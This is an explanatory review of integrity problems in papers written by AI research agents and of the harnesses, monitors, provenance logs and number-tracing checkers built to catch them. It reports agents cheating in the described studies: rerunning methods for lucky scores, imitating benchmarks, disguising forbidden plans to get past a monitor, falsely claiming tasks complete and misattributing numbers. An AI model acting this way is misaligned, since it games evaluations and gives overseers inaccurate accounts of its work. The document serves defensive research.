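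Outsiders can't settle this from the code that accompanied an earlier submission. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), written by an AI auditor, found no experimental results in the files. It also flagged the four OpenAI models named in the code as nonexistent in the company's public service. All four were available, so even an auditor with access to the code can raise a false alarm when its knowledge is out of date.

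Both versions report that reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. In the preprint's tables, o3 raised such concerns about 26 to 51% of the papers, depending on the technique, and gave passing scores to 26 to 52% of those. In three of the six set-ups, o4-mini passed every paper it had flagged, but it had flagged only a handful.

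Jiang and colleagues told the reviewers to look for fabrication in a test on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. With this instruction, the share of papers that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. The preprint reports these rates only for real and fabricated papers combined, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. When used as a detector, o3 caught 82% of the fabricated papers but wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones, while GPT-4.1 flagged no papers at all.

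Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper can be accepted. This would make concerns affect the decision, but it would also send many honest papers to senior reviewers. Jiang and colleagues warn that false flags may fall most heavily on people who write in an unusual style, including non-native English speakers.

Automated reviewers also miss faults that are visible in the text. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether such reviewers notice when a paper's results, interpretations and claims are inconsistent, and found that these flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. AI reviewers also missed over 85% of the mismatches that FabScore detected, according to its developers.

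### Why a plausible paper can pass

A human reviewer can judge whether a method makes sense, the comparisons look fair and the numbers are consistent with one another. An invented table can pass all of these checks. The reviewer cannot tell from the paper alone whether anyone ran the experiment, because the paper is only the author's account of what happened.

Reviewers also have little time to look further. For its main track, NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to submit code but does not generally require it, and it tells reviewers that they need not read supplementary material. The ICLR chairs write that checking a paper's correctness can take a huge amount of work.

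Several agent-written papers have passed peer review under these conditions. The best known is the workshop paper by The AI Scientist-v2, whose developers later found possible overlap between the paper's datasets. Luo and colleagues list two more systems with accepted papers, Carl at an ICLR 2025 workshop and Zochi at the main ACL 2025 conference. Both systems needed human experts to check the work at three points before it could continue, so the acceptances don't measure what an agent can do alone.

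None of this suggests that the three systems invented their experiments, but a reviewer with only the text would have had little way to tell if they had. Acceptance still gives some information about fabrication. Among the claims FabScore could reach a verdict on, it labelled a smaller share as fabricated in papers Agents4Science accepted than in papers the conference rejected.

False references are a useful test of how closely reviewers check facts, because anyone can look up a reference without code or special hardware. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the company GPTZero examined 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero benefits from such findings because it sells detection software, but others have found the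 same problem. *HalluCitation Matters*, by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, identified about 300 affected papers at ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025. Reviewers for ACL 2026 caught some affected papers, but ACL found more than 100 others among its accepted papers only in its final checks.

Fortune (2026) notes that, by long-standing academic norms, one fabricated citation would in principle justify rejection. Such a citation doesn't mean that the paper's experiments are false, and the 51 papers in which GPTZero found fabricated citations are only about 1% of those it examined. But if three reviewers can miss a citation of a nonexistent paper, they are also unlikely to notice an experiment that was never run.

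### What conferences require

Luo and colleagues propose that journals and conferences require and audit the complete logs and code for any paper produced by an autonomous system. The main conferences have so far focused on who wrote a paper and who is responsible for it.

NeurIPS does not allow agents or language models as authors on main-track papers, and it holds the human authors responsible for everything in them. Authors must describe an agent's role if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, but they don't have to report basic help with code.

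ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use, and authors must disclose whether AI helped propose hypotheses, design experiments, implement methods or interpret results. If a model introduces a substantial falsehood, the authors have violated the code of ethics. For an agent-written paper, this disclosure would cover almost every stage of the research. A reviewer would learn from it that an agent had run the experiments, but not how many it had run or which ones it had left out of the paper.

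Making authors liable gives them a reason to check their agents' work, though they may not know what to look for. Library Learning Space (2026) summarises a talk by Nihar Shah, one of Luo's co-authors, on the faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. Finding these faults took a lot of investigation, which suggests that people who use such tools could unknowingly publish flawed results.

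The closest thing to a log requirement covers how a paper's text was written. The position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), which publishes arguments rather than experiments, required people to write the text themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs ran a commercial AI detector on the submissions and rejected 178, or 18.4%, without review. For another 123, they requested a version history with three saved stages: the paper before AI edits, the paper just after the main AI edits, and the final text. The chairs expect such audit trails to become the default.

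This kind of history can show who developed an argument, but not whether a result is true. A person may write every word of a paper about data an agent invented, and a careful experimenter may let a model write the prose. A venue therefore can't use an AI-text detector to decide which papers should come with an agent's logs. If it requires logs only for research done by agents, it has to rely on authors to admit that an agent did the work. Requiring logs for every paper would avoid this, but most human researchers don't keep such complete records.

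### Objections to compulsory logs

Auditing takes people's time even if a model reads the logs, because someone has to check the flags. If a conference received 20,000 submissions, roughly as many as NeurIPS 2025, and 5% had one particular fault, an auditor as accurate as Luo and colleagues' would flag about 6,500 papers, 5,700 of them wrongly. At two hours each, checking the flags would take 13,000 hours. A venue could reduce this by auditing only the papers it is about to accept, as ACL did in its final reference checks. With an acceptance rate of 25%, the work would fall to roughly 3,200 hours.

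Confidentiality is a more awkward problem, because logs can contain unpublished ideas, private data and passwords. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to give submitted code to any language model it hasn't approved, and ICML's *LLM Policy* lets authors insist on reviewers who don't use language models. A venue could still run its own approved auditor under these rules. The position paper track has already done something similar with its AI detector, under an agreement that the company would keep no data. Anonymity is harder to preserve, because logs are full of user names and file paths. NeurIPS requires authors to remove identifying details from supplementary files, so they would have to edit the logs before submitting them, which would make other changes harder to spot.

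The number of papers could overwhelm any audit. In another *Position* paper, Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn of "denominator gaming", which exploits conferences' tendency to keep their acceptance rates roughly stable. If a venue accepts 25% of submissions, 1,000 worthless papers create about 250 extra places for other people's work. For its 2027 conference, ICLR has limited each author to 20 papers, and it allows newcomers only one paper without a co-author qualified to review. ICML has tightened its rules against splitting one piece of work into many similar papers, a practice it says generative AI has made worse. Such limits would make auditing more feasible, but requiring logs would do little on its own to reduce the number of submissions, because an agent can produce a log with almost no extra effort.

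The most serious objection is that authors control the records they submit. Luo and colleagues edited logs to show a planted leak, and a dishonest author could just as easily edit them to hide a real one. An agent that can invent a results table can also invent a matching log. Authors could even mislead a venue with a genuine log by running an agent on the same question ten times and submitting only the most successful project. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail against deliberate deception or faults that never appear in the logs.

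Mandatory logs would still expose many careless errors, which seem to be more common in agents' work than planned deception. When agents break rules, they often leave evidence in code comments and result files, and an author who hasn't noticed a fault has no reason to remove it. To catch authors who want to hide something, a venue would need records that authors can't alter or selectively submit, so someone else would have to keep the log while the agent works.

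## Rules enforced while the agent works

Separate software that runs an agent's experiments and keeps the log can also withhold the score of any experiment that breaks a rule. Few systems have strong checks of this kind. Of the nine systems in Ding and colleagues' survey that run a closed research cycle, only one was shown to have tested its results against something outside itself during the cycle, and it predates language-model agents.

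### One method's path through Anthropic's harness

In their August 2026 study at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues built a harness with several such rules. Their agents looked for ways to train ten faults, such as deception, out of small language models. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

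The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the harness calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean of these values, which is zero if a method fails to improve any one benchmark.

The best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model can correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, but may give another answer if a user offers a tip for a pleasing answer or a document in the prompt says Sydney. The method trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, to teach it to correct false statements without contradicting true ones too.

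Before training, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" giving the method, data, settings and reasons for expecting it to work, but no results. The harness froze this text and later posted it unchanged beside the score, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards. Testing the explanation would still take an ablation.

A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, then read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data, trained on text written by the agent or another leading model, or generated data with a larger model. The deception method took its training answers from Gemma itself and its false statements from short lists of facts in the code. The monitor blocks training on test questions, which PostTrainBench's judge had caught agents doing. But an agent can still write new examples that imitate a benchmark's format, and the monitor has to judge whether they resemble it too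 closely.

A second monitor compared the mini-paper with the code. It rejected the method if the two differed materially, or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Mismatches like these were the most common fault Lee and colleagues found in their audit of finished papers. The comparison can't catch a mistake that appears in both places, such as a flawed formula that the paper states and the code implements. It also doesn't cover references, and the deception mini-paper gives a 2024 preprint the wrong title and year.

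Approval applied only to the exact code that the monitors had read, so the agent needed a new approval after any edit. The evaluator scored only approved code. An agent therefore couldn't get a harmless version approved and then run a different one, but it could run the approved version repeatedly to try to get a high score by chance.

The agent submitted its trained model to a separate program, which tested it and returned only summary scores. The agent couldn't edit the scoring code, and it couldn't extract hidden labels as agents had in the earlier weak-to-strong study. The scores were still noisy because benchmarks had only about 200 test examples on average. With a baseline of 50%, each extra correct answer closed 1% of the gap to a perfect score.

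The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged general ability, but it could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods. Five of them, including the deception method, lost between 9.5 and 12 points and still passed.

The last safeguard was a held-out benchmark, stored under a separate user account that the operating system prevented the agents from reading. This kept the test secret without relying on a monitor's judgement, but it couldn't ensure that the test was broad enough. In a side experiment, agents worked against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out one. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it made the result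 worse. Checking only the held-out benchmark would have suggested that the method worked generally.

### What the agents tried anyway

After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' trace logs, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It counted any clear attempt, even one that failed. Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged log in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%).

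In 26 of these 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one case reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and none became a reported result.

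The true rate could be higher, because 2.4% covers only what the monitor recognised. Chen and colleagues give no miss rate or false-alarm rate for any of their monitors. Measuring these would require planting known violations among honest methods. In *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, Anthropic says it is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not.

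Chen and colleagues also tested versions of the harness with parts removed. The agents worked on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Agents closed 23.3% of the gap with the full harness and 17.1% without the shared forum. Without internet access, they closed 29.4% with a literature review prepared in advance and 20.7% without one. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these figures do. None of the removed parts was an integrity rule, so the experiment can't show which rules prevented cheating.

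A separate week-long run is better evidence that a rule can change the reported result. Twelve agents tried to make a 32-billion-parameter model safer on ten measures, and the harness rejected versions that refused harmless requests more often than the original model. The highest-scoring submission closed 48.0% of the gap by the study's measure but failed this check, and the best submission that passed closed 21.6%. Without the rule, the agents would have reported more than twice the improvement for a model that refused more harmless requests.

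None of these rules corrected for the number of attempts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 scores is biased upwards. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. The 85% is an average over several runs, but it counts only the best method from each run. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

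The final behavioural audit also suggests that first place on the leaderboard meant little. On its ten-point deception scale, where lower is better, the winner scored 5.7, a mid-leaderboard method scored 5.4 and the untrained model scored 7.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits, but the winner could also have placed first partly by luck.

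### A pass mark that accounts for the number of attempts

A harness can build this correction into its rules. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, tested one with agents that invent stock-trading strategies and try them on past prices. A strategy counts as a discovery only if its score exceeds

*B* = √*V* × *K*(*N*)

Here *V* is the variance of all the scores so far, and *K*(*N*) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *N* useless strategies is expected to beat their average. With this rule, 36 of 37 searches reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. On data kept out of the search, neither group's strategies performed detectably better than zero, so "no discovery" was the more accurate report.

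However, an agent can lower the pass mark by submitting mediocre strategies, which reduce the variance faster than they increase *K*(*N*). By this formula, adding 100 exactly average attempts to an existing 100 lowers the pass mark by about 23%. Gençay proposes setting a minimum variance in advance, or never letting the pass mark fall.

The system also rejects exact duplicates before scoring them. A similar rule in Anthropic's harness would have blocked most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues found. Near-duplicates are harder to handle. In Gençay's searches, 100 attempts were equivalent to six to eight independent ones, so a pass mark based on 100 is probably stricter than necessary.

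### No claim without a record

Some agents report a task as complete when they have produced nothing. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Ruiying Chen, 2025) tested a remedy on eight small tasks, such as training an image model on a little data. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with prompts telling it to reflect on and criticise its work, claimed success on all eight tasks, but none passed verification.

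EviBound adds two gates. Before any code runs, the agent must write a contract that identifies the run and lists the output files and metrics it will produce. Three reviewing agents must all approve the contract, and they reject placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, ordinary software queries MLflow, a program that records experiments, to check that the run exists and finished and that the files are there. If the contract requires it, the software also checks that each metric falls within a stated range. With both gates, seven of the eight tasks passed and the first gate blocked the other. All eight took 26 minutes, compared with 24 for the prompt-only agent.

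The fall from eight false claims to none exaggerates the benefit. The prompt-only agent didn't have to log its work, and any claim without a logged record counted as false, so it may have completed some of the tasks in those eight claims.

Chen also reports a 25% rate of false claims with only the second gate, because two tasks failed verification. But the gate had correctly rejected both, so neither claim would have reached a report. In these cases, the benefit of the first gate was avoiding wasted runs. However, the task it blocked was a chart export that the agent completed successfully without it. One of the paper's tables shows five tasks passing with only the second gate and another shows six, and the descriptions of several tasks also change between sections.

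The check gives a definite answer because a record either exists or doesn't, and Chen argues that one run per task is therefore enough. But an agent may log its work on one attempt and forget on the next. If the eight tasks were a random sample, the true rate of false claims could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence, even though none were found. The two gates mainly check that evidence exists, so a script that writes an accuracy of 0.94 to the log without training anything could pass both.

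### Preregistration in human science

Human scientists have a similar safeguard called preregistration, in which they record their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, ideally in a public registry that dates the plan. Readers can then tell which analyses the researchers chose after seeing the results. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro calls the practice central to improving the credibility of experiments on people, proposes a template for experiments on AI agents, and asks journals, conferences and funders to make it standard.

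Experimental software can stop a researcher from departing from the plan, which a registry can't do. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment won't run unless the plan is identical to the committed version. When one part of the study kept failing, the researchers committed to a rule that a fifth failure would count as missing data, and they followed it.

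Outsiders also need to know when the researchers fixed the plan. The analysis in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) stops if any script has changed since the freeze, but the plan is in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm its date. For *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), the researchers published their plan on GitHub before the main runs, and GitHub's activity log dates each step. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) acknowledges that its repository's timestamp is weaker evidence than an external registration. It also discloses that the researchers chose one statistic after seeing the result.

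A preregistered plan usually covers one study and specifies what would count as support for the hypothesis. Anthropic's agents froze a separate description for each of roughly 150 methods per fault, and the descriptions made no numerical predictions. The agents could read the scores of earlier methods before writing the next description. Freezing therefore kept them from revising a method's description to fit its result, but it did not limit the number of chances to get a lucky result.

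### When a plan should change

Strict rules can also obstruct good research. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, Claude agents had to give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. Their methods reached the maximum score immediately, so the agents devised harder tests and used them to find a better method. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of their three case studies, and a second run went much the same way. If the harness had accepted only the original metric, the project would have ended with a perfect but uninformative score.

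In another of the three, departing from the plan did harm. One agent dismissed the public test as uninformative and optimised the held-out score directly. Another submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit noise. Both agents could do this because the system posted held-out scores on a leaderboard, whereas Anthropic's evaluator hid held-out scores from the agents.

A harness can let agents change their plans if it records the changes. Anthropic's agents could switch to a different method after every run, because each frozen description covered only one run. Researchers can also label unplanned analyses as exploratory, as in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, then freeze the new plan and test it on fresh data. This takes more time and data, and someone still has to judge whether the new plan is sensible. That was difficult in the backdoor project, where the agents' descriptions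 of their work became increasingly incomprehensible.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

In Anthropic's harness, the agents and the monitor that checked their code for forbidden data ran on the same model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' errors more alike than different people's errors. If two monitors each miss 20% of violations, 4% get past both when the misses are independent, and 20% do when both monitors miss the same ones.

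In a post on the forum LessWrong, Saxena describes a monitor that often failed to flag reward hacking when the agent offered a sophisticated justification, possibly because agents and monitors have similar training. Bowkis and colleagues write that optimisation favours the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. An agent that can reword a rejected proposal and try again may eventually find a version that passes, even without intending to deceive.

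Giving a monitor different information can help even if the model is the same. Anthropic's monitor for code saw what an agent submitted, while the later monitor also read the agent's reasoning and found plans to mislead the reviewer. Reading the reasoning exposes such plans only while agents write them down. Ordinary software, such as file permissions and checks for duplicate code, doesn't share a language model's blind spots, so it should enforce any rule that people can state exactly, and the monitors should handle questions of judgement.

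### Shortcuts that nobody listed

Wen and colleagues had found in the earlier study that agents take shortcuts the designers of the rules did not expect. In the August study, however, the designers had foreseen the most common form of cheating, which was to repeat a run and report only the best result. The monitor that read the logs afterwards had instructions to look for this, but the three rules for approving code before a run did not cover it. Averaging the scores of repeated runs would have removed the incentive.

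Telling agents their real goal may not be enough. A commenter on Arcadia Impact's post told Claude Fable that its true goal was to perform well on a hidden test set and that it should not overfit the validation images. The last 13 of its 20 submissions were still variations of one algorithm with different seeds. The instructions also required 20 submissions, which may have encouraged the repetition.

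A language-model monitor can respond to an unfamiliar trick better than a fixed rule can. Anthropic's monitor had a list of ten kinds of cheating, plus a catch-all for any other way of raising the score without a real improvement, but the confirmed cases fell into just three familiar categories. Either the agents tried nothing new or the monitor missed the new tricks they tried, and its reports can't show which. A final test that the agents never influenced, such as the behavioural audit, can expose an inflated score even if nobody knows how the agent inflated it, unless the same trick also works on that test.

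## Tracing each reported number to its source

A harness can reject a bad experiment, but the agent still has to put the right numbers into its paper. Suppose the bird paper reports an accuracy of 86.0% on the test data. To check that figure, a reader has to find the run that produced it and then learn enough about the run to judge whether it supports the paper's claim.

### What a usable record contains

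*Paper Pilot* (2026), a design for a system that writes scientific papers, would link every reported number to the version of the code, a hash of the data, the seed, the software environment, the logs and the outputs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash of the test set matches the original, an auditor knows that the agent didn't drop the fifty hardest photographs. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the software environment alone can change a score. The record also needs the run's settings, which in the bird example would show that the new method trained for three hours and the baseline for one.

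A research agent's record should also list every attempted run, including those that crashed and those the agent discarded. Without that list, a reader can't tell the best of thirty runs from a single run. Each number in the paper also needs a link to its exact location in an output file. Otherwise, even a reader with a complete archive has to search thousands of files for "86.0". Agents can supply these links in bulk. The ledger in the 936-agent project covered 1.92 million numbers. Such record-keeping predates language models. Ding and colleagues note that early "robot scientists", which ran yeast experiments in the 2000s, logged their hypotheses and provenance in a form that other software could read.

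*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes K-Veritas, a program that collects much of this automatically. A researcher types its name in front of the command that starts an experiment, and the program observes the run from outside. One published record covers the training of a small language model. It lists the command, the hardware, the running time (2 hours and 23 minutes), the seed (1337) and the final validation loss (1.1907), which measures prediction error. It also contains hashes of the code, data and environment, and the number of runs started (one), kept (one) and failed (none). Someone still has to match the numbers in a paper to the record.

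### From files to claims

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a common vocabulary for provenance. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) describes its three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a chart. An activity is a process that uses entities or generates new ones. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term is much broader than "research agent".

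In the bird project, the evaluation run is an activity. It used two entities, version 22 of the network and the test photographs, and generated a third, the results file. Writing the paper is another activity, which used the results file and generated the table containing 86.0%. PROV associates the research agent with both activities and can also record that the agent acted on behalf of the person who set the task.

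A reader starts at the table and follows the links back from the 86.0% to the photographs and network that produced it. The reader can then see whether the number is really a score on the validation photographs, and whether it belongs to version 17.

A record at this level traces a whole table, which may contain dozens of numbers. It shows what the table came from, but not whether the evidence supports each statement in the paper. An agent can base a sentence on an earlier draft even though the data contradict that sentence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) therefore proposes giving each claim its own entry in the trace log.

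In one example, a draft says that a method scored 87.4. The system extracts this sentence as a claim and links it to the metrics file of run 7. A checking program reads the value there, finds 84.7, and attaches a verdict of "fail" to the claim, along with the two numbers and the program's version. A reviewer can then ask for every claim in the final paper that failed its check or has no evidence, instead of reading thousands of logged steps. If the agent corrects the sentence, the log keeps the old claim and its verdict. If a laboratory has to hide private data, the log keeps the entry and removes only its contents, so a reviewer can tell private evidence from missing evidence. The traces can also be exported to PROV.

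Yin and colleagues have not tested whether their design saves reviewers time. ScientistOne, a research agent from Google, has a working version of the central idea (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026). As it writes, the agent tags each sentence containing a number with a line of its experiment log, and software then checks the number against that line. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as "80GB", which referred to a processor's memory.

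However, the comparison allows a difference of 5%, so the 87.4 in Yin and colleagues' example would pass, because it is only about 3% above the true 84.7. The software also doesn't check that the log line describes the same quantity as the sentence, so a number tagged to the wrong experiment would pass too. A paper whose numbers are all traceable can still misdescribe its method. One ScientistOne paper claimed that a language model had guided the search, although its code never called one.

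### What a sealed log proves

An agent or its operator could edit a log. An append-only log makes this harder by accepting new entries but no changes or deletions. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an early entry invalidates every later hash. Whoever holds the whole log could still recalculate the chain, so an outside party needs to keep or sign a copy of the latest hash. K-Veritas sends only a hash of the full record to a separate service, which signs it with a key the researcher never has. The data stay private, and anyone can later check whether the record has changed.

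A hash chain over a log doesn't show that the entries were true when the software wrote them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the log kept by an agent's harness, then making the harness falsify the log. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

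Logs can also be missing entries even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, sometimes rejected a reply from the model and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in the logs indicated a gap.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that seals can't solve the problem of missing entries. In research, for example, an agent that made eleven runs and left one out could produce the same log as an agent that made ten and logged them all. Every signature would be valid, and no one could tell the two cases apart from the log alone. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. K-Veritas goes further by counting every run it observes, including failures, but Keita and Homan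 acknowledge that it can't count runs made without it.

An auditor therefore needs a second record that the agent doesn't write. Dai and colleagues kept one outside the harness, listing every message to and from the model and every program that started. They then compared it with the harness's own log, looking for entries that appeared in only one of them. With all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. The tasks were short coding problems, but a laboratory may already have a suitable second record for machine learning experiments. The scheduler that assigns jobs to its graphics processors would list a training run even if the agent's log omitted it.

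Keita and Homan acknowledge that a true and complete record can still describe a worthless experiment. K-Veritas would have given a valid signature to the success rate that the FabScore audit traced to random noise. But the sealed record would preserve the code, so an auditor could find the fault by reading the code.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Most agents don't keep such records, so an auditor has to trace numbers through whatever files the agents left behind. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond fabrication*, using the 135 papers that an LLM judge had graded in *Into the Unknown*.

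The papers' failure rate was 52% on the judge's criteria about whether a paper's description matched its code, 38% on criteria about whether its numbers were traceable, 5% on selective reporting, and 1% on results typed directly into the code. Typical faults were small. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

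The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result and found no proper support for 53. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. They found no source for the remaining six.

The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker had approved. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong place, compared with 89% before the correction. Their weighted figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all results in these papers lacked support.

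| Pattern | What the paper reported | Where the number occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation from a different ablation |
| Wrong method | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's result |
| Wrong average | A mean over three seeds | One seed's result, or a different kind of error |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control experiment | The result of another arm of the study |
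| Setting, not result | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |
| Unrelated line | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

Some of the six numbers without a source were quoted from earlier papers, and the agents may have calculated others while writing and never saved them, so a missing source doesn't necessarily mean the agents made a number up.

But some of the 47 may be inventions. To test their checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues created false values by adding seven to a number's last digit, and 88% of these also appeared somewhere in the agents' files. A plausible number that an agent made up would therefore usually match one in its files by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation when the number belongs to a closely related result, as in the first four rows of the table, but it is much more plausible for the timer reading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues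 found only a few matches with unrelated lines but don't give a count for each pattern, so the true share of misattribution could be somewhat below 81%.

Meng and colleagues found clearer cases when they audited papers by The AI Scientist-v2. In one, the selected program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation. The model writing the papers had been given results from every stage, and in four of 12 papers it reported a score from the wrong stage. One of those four scores was lower than the correct one, which suggests error more than deliberate inflation.

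### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker is ordinary software with no language model. It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, but skips plain whole numbers because most are counts or years. It then searches for each extracted number in result files and logs. It doesn't search the agent's code and notes, or copies of the paper, because finding a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

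The first step is a value match, which finds every entry in a paper's files that rounds to the reported number. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and two entries matched. Another reported 0.1000 for an encoder, which compresses sensor data, and 24 entries matched.

The second step gives each matching entry a context score, based on the words it shares with the paper:

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

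*C* is the set of words around the number in the paper, or the words in its row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. *E* is the set of words in the entry's label and file path. The numerator is the number of words they share, and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of distinct words across both sets. If *C* has nine words, *E* has five and they share three, the score is 3 / √(11 × 9), or 0.30. If they share only one, the score is 0.09. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

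The best entry for 0.8749 was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and had a value of 0.87487. The paper's sentence was about half-chain entropy, and the entry scored 0.38. The best entry for 0.1000 was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. The human labels agreed with both outcomes.

The third step is a decoy test. The checker changes the last digits of the reported number to create up to ten false values, here from 0.8739 to 0.8759, and scores each the same way. It certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than every decoy. This guards against files with so many similar numbers and labels that almost any value would convincingly match one of them. No decoy scored as high as 0.8749, so the checker certified it.

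### How far to trust a pass or a failure

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and human labellers had marked 78 of those (92%) as traceable. On papers set aside until the researchers had finalized the rules, it was right 27 times out of 29.

After weighting, however, the checker certified only about a third of the traceable numbers. Of the 126 results it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so a reader who took a failed check as evidence of a false number would be wrong more often than not. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of these misses. In 18, the checker gave the highest score to the wrong entry. In 13, it found the correct entry but the context score was slightly too low, often because one sentence contained several numbers. In the other six, a decoy matched equally well.

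They compared the checker with several alternatives on 129 results not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable. The alternatives included the value match alone and Claude Opus 5.5, which received the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries. Replacing the count of shared words with a measure of similarity in meaning made the checker worse.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Accepted numbers that were traceable | Traceable numbers found |
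|---|---|---|---|
| Value match alone | 127 | 74% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 89% | 54% |
| Checker and Claude agree | 52 | 98% | 54% |

The value match alone, which checks whether a reported number appears in the agent's files, is almost useless for detecting unsupported numbers. It rejected two of the 129 numbers, and on the full set of 211 it accepted 50 of the 53 that lacked support.

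On this sample, Claude matches the checker's precision and finds many more traceable numbers. The sample favors Claude because it contains an unusually large share of numbers that the checker certifies, which are easier for Claude too. A rough correction for this lowers Claude's precision to about 85%, while the checker's weighted precision is at least 95%. On the full set, Claude accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers and the checker accepted seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can, then using a language model to prioritize the rest for human review.

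The decoy test did not improve precision on the labelled numbers, and it reduced the share of traceable numbers found from 60% to 49%. However, it cut the share of deliberately false values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The test is therefore worth keeping if invented numbers are a concern, but an auditor worried only about misplaced numbers could leave it out.

### Differences between agents and between judges

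Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. Most of the papers left out had very large result files. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to Astra's and Sol's papers having more traceable numbers, because the checker found about the same share of hand-labelled traceable numbers for Sol as for the others.

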